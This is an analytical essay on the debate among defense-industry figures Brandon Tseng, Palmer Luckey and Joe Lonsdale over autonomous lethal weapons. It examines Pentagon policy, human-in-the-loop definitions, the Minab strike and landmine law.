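# Brandon Tseng, Palmer Luckey and Joe Lonsdale on autonomous lethal weapons

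## The three men, the 2024 statements and the rule they argued about

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person switches it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some are decades old, like the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. Newer software can recognize a particular model of tank or fighter, so engineers can now build weapons that search an area and strike the targets they find. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for members of Congress. In the United States, much of the new technology comes from venture-backed companies. In the autumn of 2024, three men with a stake in those companies spoke about autonomous weapons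 within little more than a week, and the technology news site TechCrunch later reported their statements together.

### The men and their companies

Brandon Tseng was a Navy SEAL before he and his brother Ryan, an electrical engineer, founded Shield AI in 2015. The company's main product is Hivemind, software that flies an aircraft without a remote operator, GPS or a radio link, which the company calls an AI pilot. It also builds a drone, the V-BAT. MacColl (2024), in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine*, a profile for TechCrunch, reported that the brothers had raised over $1 billion and that the company had won a $198 million Coast Guard contract that year. "I want to put a million AI pilots in customers' hands," Tseng told her. By December 2025 Shield AI was valued at $5.6 billion, and Fortune (2025) reported that the big military contractors had begun testing Hivemind on experimental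 aircraft. Tseng's rule about killing has little effect on this business, since a customer can buy software that flies the aircraft and still have a person decide whether to fire.

Palmer Luckey designed the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset and founded the company behind it. Facebook bought that company for $2.3 billion in 2014, and Luckey co-founded Anduril Industries in 2017, according to Pepperdine University's *Attend President's Speaker Series Featuring Anduril and Oculus VR Founder Palmer Luckey* (2024). Anduril competes with Shield AI, has a higher valuation and makes more hardware. When Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024) profiled Luckey that July, Anduril had recently won a Navy contract to build 200 of its Dive-LD underwater drones a year. Anduril's products include weapons, so a ban on autonomous ones would probably affect the company sooner than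 it affected Tseng's software.

Investor Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, a software company that has long worked for the military, and is managing partner of the venture capital firm 8VC. At the Hudson Institute think tank's 2024 event *Defense Innovation and the New Cold War*, his host also introduced him as a co-founder of Epirus, another defense company, and an early institutional investor in Anduril. Lonsdale had therefore backed Luckey's company, while Tseng competed with it. All three stood to earn more if the Pentagon bought more autonomy, so their interests alone do not explain why only one of them drew a hard line against machines that kill on their own.

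### What each man said, and to whom

Tseng spoke first. On September 16, 2024, he appeared with executives from Palantir and other defense technology firms at a hearing that members of the House Armed Services Committee held at a University of California campus in Silicon Valley. About a week later, MacColl interviewed him at Shield AI's office in Arlington, Virginia. He told her that using lethal force "is a human decision and it will always be a human decision," and that the US military took the same view. When she asked what would happen if the military changed its position, he called that "a crazy hypothetical" and said no one wanted it.

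On September 26 Lonsdale sat on the Hudson panel with Senator Tom Cotton and Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who had also been at the California hearing. The moderator asked about sharing innovations with Israel, but Lonsdale brought up autonomy. He argued that people who ask whether AI may decide to shoot miss the whole context, and that a "stupid top-down rule" could lose the battle. He wanted technologists to show officials how battles between fleets of small armed boats change as the boats gradually move from needing a button press for every shot toward being allowed to "fire at will."

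In the automatic transcript, Lonsdale says "Stafford" asked him the question the day before. He almost certainly said "staffers," because a few sentences later he imagines "a staffer who's never played this game before."

Pepperdine's president, Jim Gash, interviewed Luckey before an audience of 400 in Malibu, California, on Tuesday, October 1 (Pepperdine University, *Palmer Luckey Receives President's Award for Excellence in Freedom*, 2024). TechCrunch (2024) reported on the talk the same day. Luckey said that adversaries were waging "a shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into keeping AI out of their weapons. Gizmodo quoted him answering critics who hold that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. He asked "where's the moral high ground in a landmine" that cannot tell a school bus from a tank.

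TechCrunch published its profile of Tseng after that talk, and Shield AI reposted it on October 9. In the profile, MacColl described remarks Luckey had made "a few days ago" and then Tseng's opposition. The article comparing all three men came out later that month.

The three men were not answering one another. Tseng gave his interview before Luckey spoke, and MacColl, not Tseng, brought Luckey into the profile. Lonsdale and Luckey could not have read Tseng's remarks, because TechCrunch had not yet published them. Lonsdale was replying to staffers, and Luckey to critics he did not name. To that extent, the debate is a reporter's arrangement of separate remarks, and it can make the men sound more opposed than they were. Lonsdale dismissed a yes-or-no question but did not answer yes, and Luckey attacked a prohibition without proposing that any particular weapon should fire unsupervised.

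### In the loop, on the loop, fully autonomous

TechCrunch defined a fully autonomous weapon as one in which an algorithm makes the final decision to kill. This definition is hard to apply because a commander decides to use the weapon, an operator decides where to launch it, and software controls what happens in the last seconds. People can disagree about which of these was the decision to kill. Military writers more often ask where the person stands in relation to the "loop," the cycle of finding a target, selecting it and firing.

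The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that American warships carry as a last defense against missiles, illustrates the differences. The U.S. Navy says it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a threat, and then assess the kill, by itself. Suppose two missiles are approaching the ship. With a human in the loop, a sailor must approve firing at each one separately. With a human on the loop, the gun fires at both by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. If the crew switched the gun on and left nobody able to intervene, it would be fully autonomous in the sense most people have in mind, which military writers also call having the human out of the loop.

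When too many missiles come in at once, an operator can turn on the algorithm and let it target them, Michael Horowitz told Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on these weapons. He said about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

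Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a Phalanx on automatic is an autonomous weapon even with a sailor supervising it. The Congressional Research Service treats supervised weapons as a separate group and reserves the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for those with the human out of the loop. Using that narrower definition, it wrote in February 2024 that the United States was not known to have any. MacColl likewise agreed with Tseng that the military did not buy fully autonomous weapons, although the Navy had for decades operated a weapon that meets the directive's definition of autonomous.

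Semi-autonomous weapons may attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups," that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The Congressional Research Service equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, though the match is loose. The operator has to choose the target, but software may find and rank the candidates, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target.

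Two weapons that Horowitz described fall on opposite sides of that line, though both could use similar recognition software. Ukrainian pilots fly attack drones by remote control, and some drones now carry software that flies them the last kilometer when Russian jamming cuts the link. Such a drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot had already picked out the target vehicle. The second weapon, a munition that flies to an area and checks one image after another until it finds a Russian tank, is autonomous because its operator has named only a type of target.

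Some older missiles are also hard to classify. After a pilot fires a radar-homing missile, Horowitz said, it travels a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after launch. The directive still classes "fire and forget" homing weapons like this as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. The classification depends partly on how people use the missile, so the same hardware could fall into either category.

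### Directive 3000.09 as it stood in 2024

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. The version in force when the three men spoke took effect on January 25, 2023. It was still the core policy on June 5, 2026, when the president ordered an update in a memorandum, which worried Senator Gallego (2026). The directive's central requirement is that builders design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

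In that phrase, "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper in which officials explained that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. "Human judgment" means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it does not require manual control. Suppose a commander studied a stretch of desert, concluded that only enemy armor was there, and released a tank-hunting munition over it for 20 minutes. The commander could claim to have exercised such judgment without approving any individual shot.

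Other clauses give the demand more substance:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from an operator.
- Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.
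- Anyone who authorizes or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Horowitz told Schneider that treaty obligations and separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force, not this directive, keep people involved in battlefield decisions. He said the directive governs how the military develops and fields weapons. That simplifies a little, since the directive also covers how they are used, but those clauses mostly refer commanders to the law of war and to the limits of what senior officials have approved.

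The directive adds a two-stage senior review for some autonomous weapons. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the reviewers check for realistic tests, adequate training and a finished legal review. If they refuse, the program stops. If engineers later change the algorithms or the intended targets so much that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval, it must go through both stages again.

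Many weapons never go to these officials for review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. A Phalanx firing at missiles under a sailor's supervision fits the second exemption. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect drones and non-lethal systems that act on equipment without physical force. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover mines, which is relevant to Luckey's comparison.

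The directive did not require a person to approve each attack, and it did not ban autonomous weapons. Lawfare described a "widespread misperception," inside and outside the Defense Department, that the policy forbade certain kinds of weapon. An official from the office that rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many in the Pentagon had thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots in the basement. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw no major new limits in it. The directive binds only the Defense Department's own organizations. A company could design a fully autonomous weapon with its own money, but American forces could not field it without the senior officials' approval, or an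 exemption or waiver.

Tseng said his rule was "also the U.S. military's standpoint." That matches the directive only if the human decision he meant was a commander's choice to release a weapon into a given area under given limits. If he meant a decision about each person or vehicle the weapon strikes, the Pentagon did not require one in 2024.

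## Tseng's rule that a person decides, and Lonsdale's objection from speed and numbers

### Tseng's position from 2023 to 2026

Tseng bases his rule on his service as a SEAL officer, when he had to decide whether to use lethal force. He holds that a person should make a decision of such moral weight. But he stated the rule less strictly when he wrote to the Senate in 2023.

Tseng (2023), in *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*, told senators that the "weaponization of autonomous systems" was inevitable. He described a Tomahawk anti-ship missile from the 1980s that could search for Soviet vessels and attack them, and called it "arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon." He meant the example to be reassuring, because people had come to trust the missile after doubting it, and he expected the same to happen with autonomous software.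 He quoted Directive 3000.09, noted that it covers lethal autonomous weapons, and said that Shield AI built its products accordingly, but he did not tell the senators that a person must make every decision to kill.

Nine months later he told MacColl that it would always be a human decision. In 2026, after the Iran war had begun, he called it "100% a human decision" in a podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*. He said this was the policy of Shield AI, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) and NATO. He said the machine's role is to carry out the commander's intent, meaning the aim and limits that a commander sets in advance. He compared the engineered limits on a weapon to those on his self-driving Tesla, which will never decide to fly because nobody built it to. Weapons will not make lethal decisions, he said,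 "if humans have not allowed them to do so."

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a Tesla cannot fly even if its owner wants it to, while a drone with a warhead and target-recognition software can attack on its own if someone permits it. Good engineering can keep the drone within its permissions, but the disagreement is about how broad those permissions should be.

His claim about American policy is true only in a loose sense, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. He cited no NATO document. If NATO did require a person to approve every strike, American policy would not meet that requirement, so he probably meant the same loose standard there.

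### One commander and a million drones

In the 2024 interview Tseng also told MacColl that "a single person could command and control a million drones," and that technology set no limit on how much one person could command. He compared this to *Ender's Game*, the 1985 novel in which a boy directs fleets. The novel is an awkward model for a rule about moral responsibility, because the boy thinks he is playing a training game and learns only afterward that he has destroyed a real enemy. By 2026 Tseng expected every modern military to announce a million-drone force within five years.

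He remembers human control working very differently in Afghanistan, where colonels and generals sat in large operations centers, watched video from Predator drones and decided whether to strike, while analysts estimated the risk to civilians. By his rough count, they called off 25 missions for every Hellfire missile they fired, sometimes because they did not know who was inside a building. Much of the value of having people decide lay in those refusals. It took a roomful of people to reach them, and one person cannot give a million drones nearly as much attention.

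So it matters what the person is deciding. Suppose a commander sends 1,000 drones against an armored brigade:

- If the decision covers each shot, somebody approves every drone's final attack.
- If it covers each target, somebody marks every vehicle or formation, and software works out which drone hits what, and when.
- If it covers the mission, the commander orders the drones to destroy any armor in a certain valley before dawn, and software finds the vehicles.

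By the Pentagon's definitions, only the mission order makes the drones autonomous. Tseng's words fit all of these arrangements.

### Lonsdale's naval battle and the dial

At the Hudson Institute, Lonsdale described a fight with China involving 6,000 small, armed, autonomous vessels alongside large warships. He wanted people who had built strategy games like StarCraft to simulate it for officials. In one run, the American side would have to press a button every time a boat fired, and the Chinese side would not. In later runs, the designers would "turn the dial further," until the American boats could fire at will in a certain position. He was sure the officials would see that a simple rule would have destroyed their own fleet, but this was a prediction, and he had no simulation results to support it.

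When TechCrunch later put the question to him, he replied that autonomy was a dial with several dimensions. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* took a similar line in 2025, after a defense startup founder persuaded its writer that autonomous weapons lie on a continuum. Some plausible dimensions, offered here as illustrations and not as Lonsdale's own list, are these:

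- **Target type:** only incoming missiles, or also warships, small boats or people.
- **Area:** a few square miles of empty sea, or a strait full of fishing boats.
- **Time:** ten minutes, or a week.
- **Purpose:** defending a ship under attack, or going out to hunt.

A military can set one of these tightly and another loosely. A Phalanx in automatic mode needs no approval for each burst, but it fires only at threats closing on its own ship. That is why few people object to it, although it can fire with less human approval than many weapons that alarm them.

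The setting at sea also favors Lonsdale. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his time as an Army Ranger platoon leader to argue that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat. Yet he allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude and the open ocean. A battle with China might take place near a coast, however, where the software would have to tell armed boats from fishing boats and ferries.

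### How many approvals a person can give

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. At five seconds per approval, one operator can clear 12 shots a minute, or 120 in ten minutes. If each of the 6,000 boats in Lonsdale's scenario fires once in that time, the fleet needs 50 operators. One person approving a million shots would need about 58 days of nonstop work.

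The table shows how many operators a force would need to finish in ten minutes if every boat or drone attacked once.

| What a person approves | 6,000 boats | 1,000,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 50 | 8,334 |
| Each group of 20 attacks | 3 | 417 |
| The whole mission | 1 | 1 |

Fifty operators is not many for a navy, so the number of boats alone does not make it impractical for a person to approve every shot. But in real battles, requests for approval come in bursts. If all 6,000 boats needed an answer within the same 30 seconds, each operator could handle only six, and the fleet would need 1,000 operators.

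Delay may matter more than the total. In five seconds, a boat moving at 40 knots covers about 100 meters, which a commander could often accept, but a missile flying at 300 meters a second covers 1.5 kilometers. Lonsdale's objection is therefore strongest for defense against fast weapons, where the Pentagon already exempts some supervised systems from senior review and ARI would exclude time-critical defenses from its minimum. A person has more time to decide in slower attacks. ARI quotes the researcher Paul Scharre, who wrote that for many uses a person could still authorize the targets without much delay, because the weapon would steer itself.

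### What jamming does to the scheme

All of this assumes that the boats can send a request to an operator and receive an answer. Tseng told Masters of Scale that drones in Ukraine face GPS and communications jamming on every mission. If the boats cannot receive answers, having 8,000 operators instead of 50 does not help.

A drone that loses its link before anyone has approved an attack can hold fire and return, or it can act on an earlier instruction. If that instruction was to destroy any tank in the valley, software selects the target and nobody can stop it. Hivemind does not determine which happens, since the customer can still forbid it to fire. But an attack drone that holds fire whenever it is jammed is of little use, because the enemy would soon learn to jam it.

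Jamming is therefore a stronger argument for Lonsdale's position than the number of boats he cites. ARI, which wants people to keep control, concedes that lost communications are the strongest operational case for removing human control. It adds that the risk of an unintended attack is also highest then, because no one can call the weapon back. A drone can attack through jamming and still follow Tseng's rule only if a person makes the decision before launch.

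### Whether a few seconds is enough to judge

Even where the link works, an operator who approves a shot every five seconds may be deciding very little. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Research that ARI cites found that this bias gets worse when people have less time.

ARI's main examples come from the Patriot, an air defense missile system that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. In one case, involving a British Tornado jet, the operator had less than ten seconds. Afterward the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Then a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready," meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. He either did not know the order would do this or forgot under pressure, so he gave it without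 deciding to shoot anything down. The Patriot ran on older, rule-based software and worked under extreme time pressure, so the case is weaker evidence about slower attacks by newer weapons.

The evidence for five seconds is thin. ARI says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably up to about seven. It bases this on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friend from foe. An operator approving the hundredth boat in a row is in a different position from a driver taking in one traffic scene. ARI also says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot properly process and override a recommendation, which makes five seconds a strange minimum. It presents the figure as a bare minimum and says that operators also need training, displays that explain the machine's recommendation,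 and commanders who expect them to question it. Under its proposal, commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress.

More time does not guarantee a good decision either. Ramos was 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorized his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in what he was hearing, though he still wants a person to make the final decision.

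### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. A preliminary American assessment also found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

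Nothing published so far suggests that a weapon chose the school by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, but this was his own assessment. AI was used earlier in the targeting process, through the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir, which Lonsdale co-founded. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

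The site had once been part of an Iranian military compound. An intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. The imagery was seven years old. CNN's sources said that the targeting platform displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

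Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who said the compound was probably on a target list people had compiled over decades. He argued that AI might well have caught the mistake, since an internet search turned up the school. Bloomberg later reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the site based on the outdated record and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

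These accounts are compatible. Most likely, people failed to update a record, Maven turned that record into a recommendation, and people approved the recommendation. The evidence for this sequence comes mostly from unnamed sources.

It is harder to say that haste caused the deaths. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets in advance. No one has published how long anyone spent on the school. A reviewer who studied the same outdated image for an hour might still have approved the strike. A five-second minimum would almost certainly not have changed the outcome, but a recent satellite image or the analyst's note could have.

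Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged," and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). If Petraeus is right, the Minab strike complied with Tseng's rule.

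### How far Tseng's rule differs from a setting on the dial

Tseng's rule could be applied strictly with a dozen drones and a working radio link. A person could look at every target and refuse to approve a strike, as officers did in Afghanistan. Lonsdale's boats would break the rule by firing at will.

One commander cannot individually approve every attack by a million drones. Even if the commander approved a million attacks in groups of 20, at five seconds per group, it would take nearly three days. In a battle, the commander would have to approve the mission and say what kinds of target the drones may attack, where and for how long. Those are settings on Lonsdale's dial. His boats would also satisfy Tseng's rule, since a person would have sent them to their position and given them permission to fire. If the rule is read this broadly, it excludes only weapons that start an attack nobody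 ordered, and Lonsdale did not propose any.

The one remaining difference is that Tseng says there is a point past which no military should ever go, while Lonsdale would have officials study the battle before setting any limit. But Tseng has not said where that point is. His argument from experience suggests a narrow reading, because a SEAL deciding whether to shoot usually knows whom he is aiming at, and the commander of a million drones would not. To make the rule stricter than a dial setting, he could say, for example, that a person must choose every formation the drones attack, or that software may never select people as targets. The first limit would probably also mean giving up the idea of one person commanding all the drones.

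## Luckey's landmine argument

Tseng says a machine must never make the decision to kill. Luckey denies that keeping machines out of the decision makes a military more moral. At Pepperdine, he said he saw no "moral high ground" in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* also quoted him asking what "moral victory" there was in having to use larger bombs, with more collateral damage, because of a ban on weapons that can get past Russian or Chinese jamming and strike precisely.

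### How the argument changed between 2022 and 2026

Luckey had already used the phrase "moral high ground" at a recruiting talk in Sydney in August 2022. Scott-Stevenson reports in *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war* that he said there was no moral high ground in refusing to work on autonomous weapons, because "less principled people" would build them instead. That argument is about who should build the weapons, and it would justify building almost anything a rival might build. At Pepperdine, he argued instead that the weapons themselves could be better.

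Luckey gave the fullest version of the argument at a TED conference in April 2025, as Defence Connect reported in *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*. He said "I love killer robots," then argued that each use should be judged separately, on whether it is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for the force. He called refusing a technology that could lead to better results "an abdication of responsibility."

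By December 2025, Luckey was making a broader argument without the landmine comparison. Thubron, in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, quoted him telling Fox News that killing is too "morally fraught" not to use the best technology available. He saw no moral high ground in using inferior technology, even if it let people say they never let a robot decide who dies. In a May 2026 interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), he turned to accuracy, saying that software could not mistake a Chinese destroyer for a fishing boat.

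### Anduril's explanation

After the Pepperdine talk, an Anduril spokesperson said Luckey had not meant that robots should decide to kill on their own, and that he was worried about bad people using harmful AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Debate grows on AI weapons making life-or-death decisions* (2024). Luckey did express a similar worry at the event, where Pepperdine University quoted him as worrying about "dumb AI being used by evil people," but he was explaining whether he feared AI. He used the landmine to answer people who say a robot should never decide who lives and who dies, and he would have had no reason to argue with them if he shared their view.

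Trae Stephens, who co-founded Anduril with Luckey, had earlier said he wanted an accountable person "in the loop" for decisions that could involve killing. The spokesperson denied that the two men disagreed. If "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, the denial is hard to believe. In Sydney, though, Luckey promised that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop" and said the software makes no life-or-death decision "without a person who's directly responsible for that happening." The same evening, he said people could not individually pilot billions of robots.

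An officer who orders a minefield is responsible for it without approving any individual explosion. If Luckey and Stephens both mean that kind of responsibility, they agree, and the spokesperson was right. But then the phrase means much less than most listeners would think. The company's statement also fits poorly with the Fox News interview, because Luckey gave no moral weight there to being able to say that a robot never decides.

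### What follows from the premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Militaries already use weapons that kill without human judgment at the moment of attack.
2. A weapon that can tell a school bus from a tank harms fewer civilians than one that cannot.
3. Refusing the better weapon is therefore no moral gain.

The first premise is true. At TED, Luckey mentioned anti-ship mines, missiles that home in on radars, and the Aegis system on American destroyers, which can fire at targets by itself. But a military practice can be decades old and still be wrong. The premise works best against a critic who accepts landmines but rejects all machine targeting, and many critics would happily give up both.

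The second premise holds if the armies lay the same number of mines in the same places. Even then, the conclusion applies to fewer weapons than Luckey's wording suggests. An ordinary mine attacks every vehicle that sets it off, so adding a sensor can only spare some of them. If the sensor mistakes a bus for a tank, the mine attacks a bus that the old mine would have attacked too. But a drone searching a town attacks only what its software identifies as a target, so the same mistake kills passengers who would not otherwise have been attacked.

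So a person can accept the smarter mine and still oppose drones that hunt for targets. Drones that hunt people are even further from Luckey's example than drones that hunt tanks. A tank has a distinctive shape and no civilian use, but a fighter may look like a farmer, and the law of war protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

### Larger bombs and jamming

Physics gives some support to Luckey's point about bombs. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the explosive's weight. If jamming makes a bomb land twice as far from its target, the bomb needs roughly eight times as much explosive to do the same damage, and the blast reaches more people nearby. A small weapon that steers itself despite jamming could spare those people.

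But that weapon does not have to choose its own target. With Ukraine's semi-autonomous drones, the pilot picks the vehicle, and the drone stays precise if the radio link then fails. Luckey's objection is therefore an argument against banning onboard guidance, and few critics of autonomous weapons want such a ban. It supports his wider case only when a target appears after the link has failed, or moves so far that the weapon has to search for it again.

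### The "shadow campaign" at the United Nations

Luckey blamed the pressure for a ban on adversaries who were tricking Western countries at the UN. Gizmodo's report of the talk includes no evidence for this, and the public record suggests that the pressure came from people who campaigned openly and did not represent American adversaries. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and International Committee of the Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked governments for specific prohibitions and restrictions, according to Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2024, officials from more than 100 countries met in Vienna, where Austria's foreign minister said this was "the Oppenheimer Moment of our generation," Fortune (2024) reported.

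Russia has done little to present itself as a supporter of restraint. The Express Tribune reported that a Russian diplomat's remarks in a UN debate suggested that Russia's priorities differed from those of countries that put human control first. Luckey's argument is stronger for China. In 2018 Chinese diplomats told a UN meeting that they favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and a country could gain from a ban that it expected only its rivals to obey. But China took that position in public, and although nobody can rule out a secret effort as well, the movement for a ban can be explained without one.

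Luckey's word alone is weak support here. In the same interview he called himself a propagandist and said, "I'll twist the truth."

### What the law says about mines

TechCrunch responded to Luckey's landmine remark by saying that the United States had agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, which was only partly right in 2024. In June 2022 the Biden administration had committed not to develop, produce or acquire them, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The policy also barred American forces from using them outside the Korean Peninsula, as Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* noted. But a later president could cancel that policy, and the United States has never joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans these mines outright. Within weeks of Luckey's talk, the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel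 mines to Ukraine under an exception to its own policy, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

The reply also concerned anti-vehicle mines, the kind that a bus or a tank sets off, which the Ottawa treaty allows. The treaty covers mines that explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person," in the definition that FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, quotes. Anti-vehicle mines fall under the Amended Mines Protocol, which the United States has accepted. The protocol requires armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, record where they lay mines, and deal with them promptly once the fighting ends.

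An anti-vehicle mine that cannot recognize a bus can therefore be lawful if a commander puts it where only military traffic is likely and warns civilians where possible. The commander has to distinguish military from civilian traffic in advance, by choosing the place. The Ottawa treaty bans mines set off by a person's presence, even if they recognize enemy soldiers perfectly. Luckey's bus-sparing mine is legal for the treaty's members because it targets vehicles.

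American policy changed again on December 2, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on landmines. President Trump had rescinded the 2022 policy, and the Department of War (2025) set interim rules for both kinds of mine:

- Every mine that American forces activate must be built to destroy itself within 30 days, with a backup feature that deactivates it.
- The policy sets no geographic limits. The generals and admirals who lead the combatant commands may authorize mines in major contingencies "or other exceptional circumstances."
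- The services may buy systems that troops switch on remotely when a threat is near and switch off when it passes.

Hegseth asked for a recommended permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one, and the interim rules stay in force until he signs a replacement. A self-destruct mechanism makes a mine less likely to kill somebody years after a war, but it does not protect a bus that reaches the mine while it is still active. FCNL also reports experts' warnings that these mechanisms often fail.

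### Other choices than a blind mine

Luckey compares a smart mine with a blind one, but an army could also lay no mine, or use one that a person controls. Hegseth's memo allows for remotely activated systems. If 100 vehicles cross a field in a day, one soldier with a camera could judge each of them. Because the mines do not move, a buried cable could carry the order without any risk of radio jamming. Luckey's argument at TED that wars are too large for one operator per machine is weak here, since one operator can watch a whole field.

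Luckey's best reply is that armies often lay mines because they have too few soldiers to watch the ground. The memo praises mines for needing less manpower, and shellfire can cut a cable or kill the person watching. Leaving the field empty may also cost civilian lives if it lets an invading army through. These replies justify the smart mine in some places, but refusing it can still be a moral gain in others, where the person with the camera would do better.

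### Who answers for a mistake

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Jacobin interviewed for *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), published the best-known version of the accountability objection. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. With a truly autonomous weapon, he argued, the programmers could not have foreseen the particular attack, the commander did not choose it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless.

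A defender of autonomous weapons can argue that the commander is responsible for choosing to release a weapon with a known error rate, much as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that scatter. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, also holds that responsibility in war remains human. But the defender's argument holds only if someone has measured the error rate and told the commander. If the sensor fails to recognize buses in fog and nobody tested it in fog, the designers, the testers and the commander can all blame one another.

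Blind mines have the same problem, since the soldiers who laid them are usually far away when a bus drives over one. The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab strike, which shows that human approval does not guarantee an answer either. The objection is a good reason to demand realistic tests and a named commander for every autonomous weapon, but it does little to justify choosing blind mines instead. Luckey appears to accept at least the need for a named commander, because he asks whether people are taking responsibility.

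### Whether being killed by a machine is wrong in itself

Some critics would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Camosy (2026) argued in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* that leaving human lives at the mercy of robots, with no human input, goes against the principles of our civilization. People who share this view often say that a killer owes the victim at least some thought about whether the death is necessary. A soldier can also see fear or an attempt to surrender and decide not to shoot.

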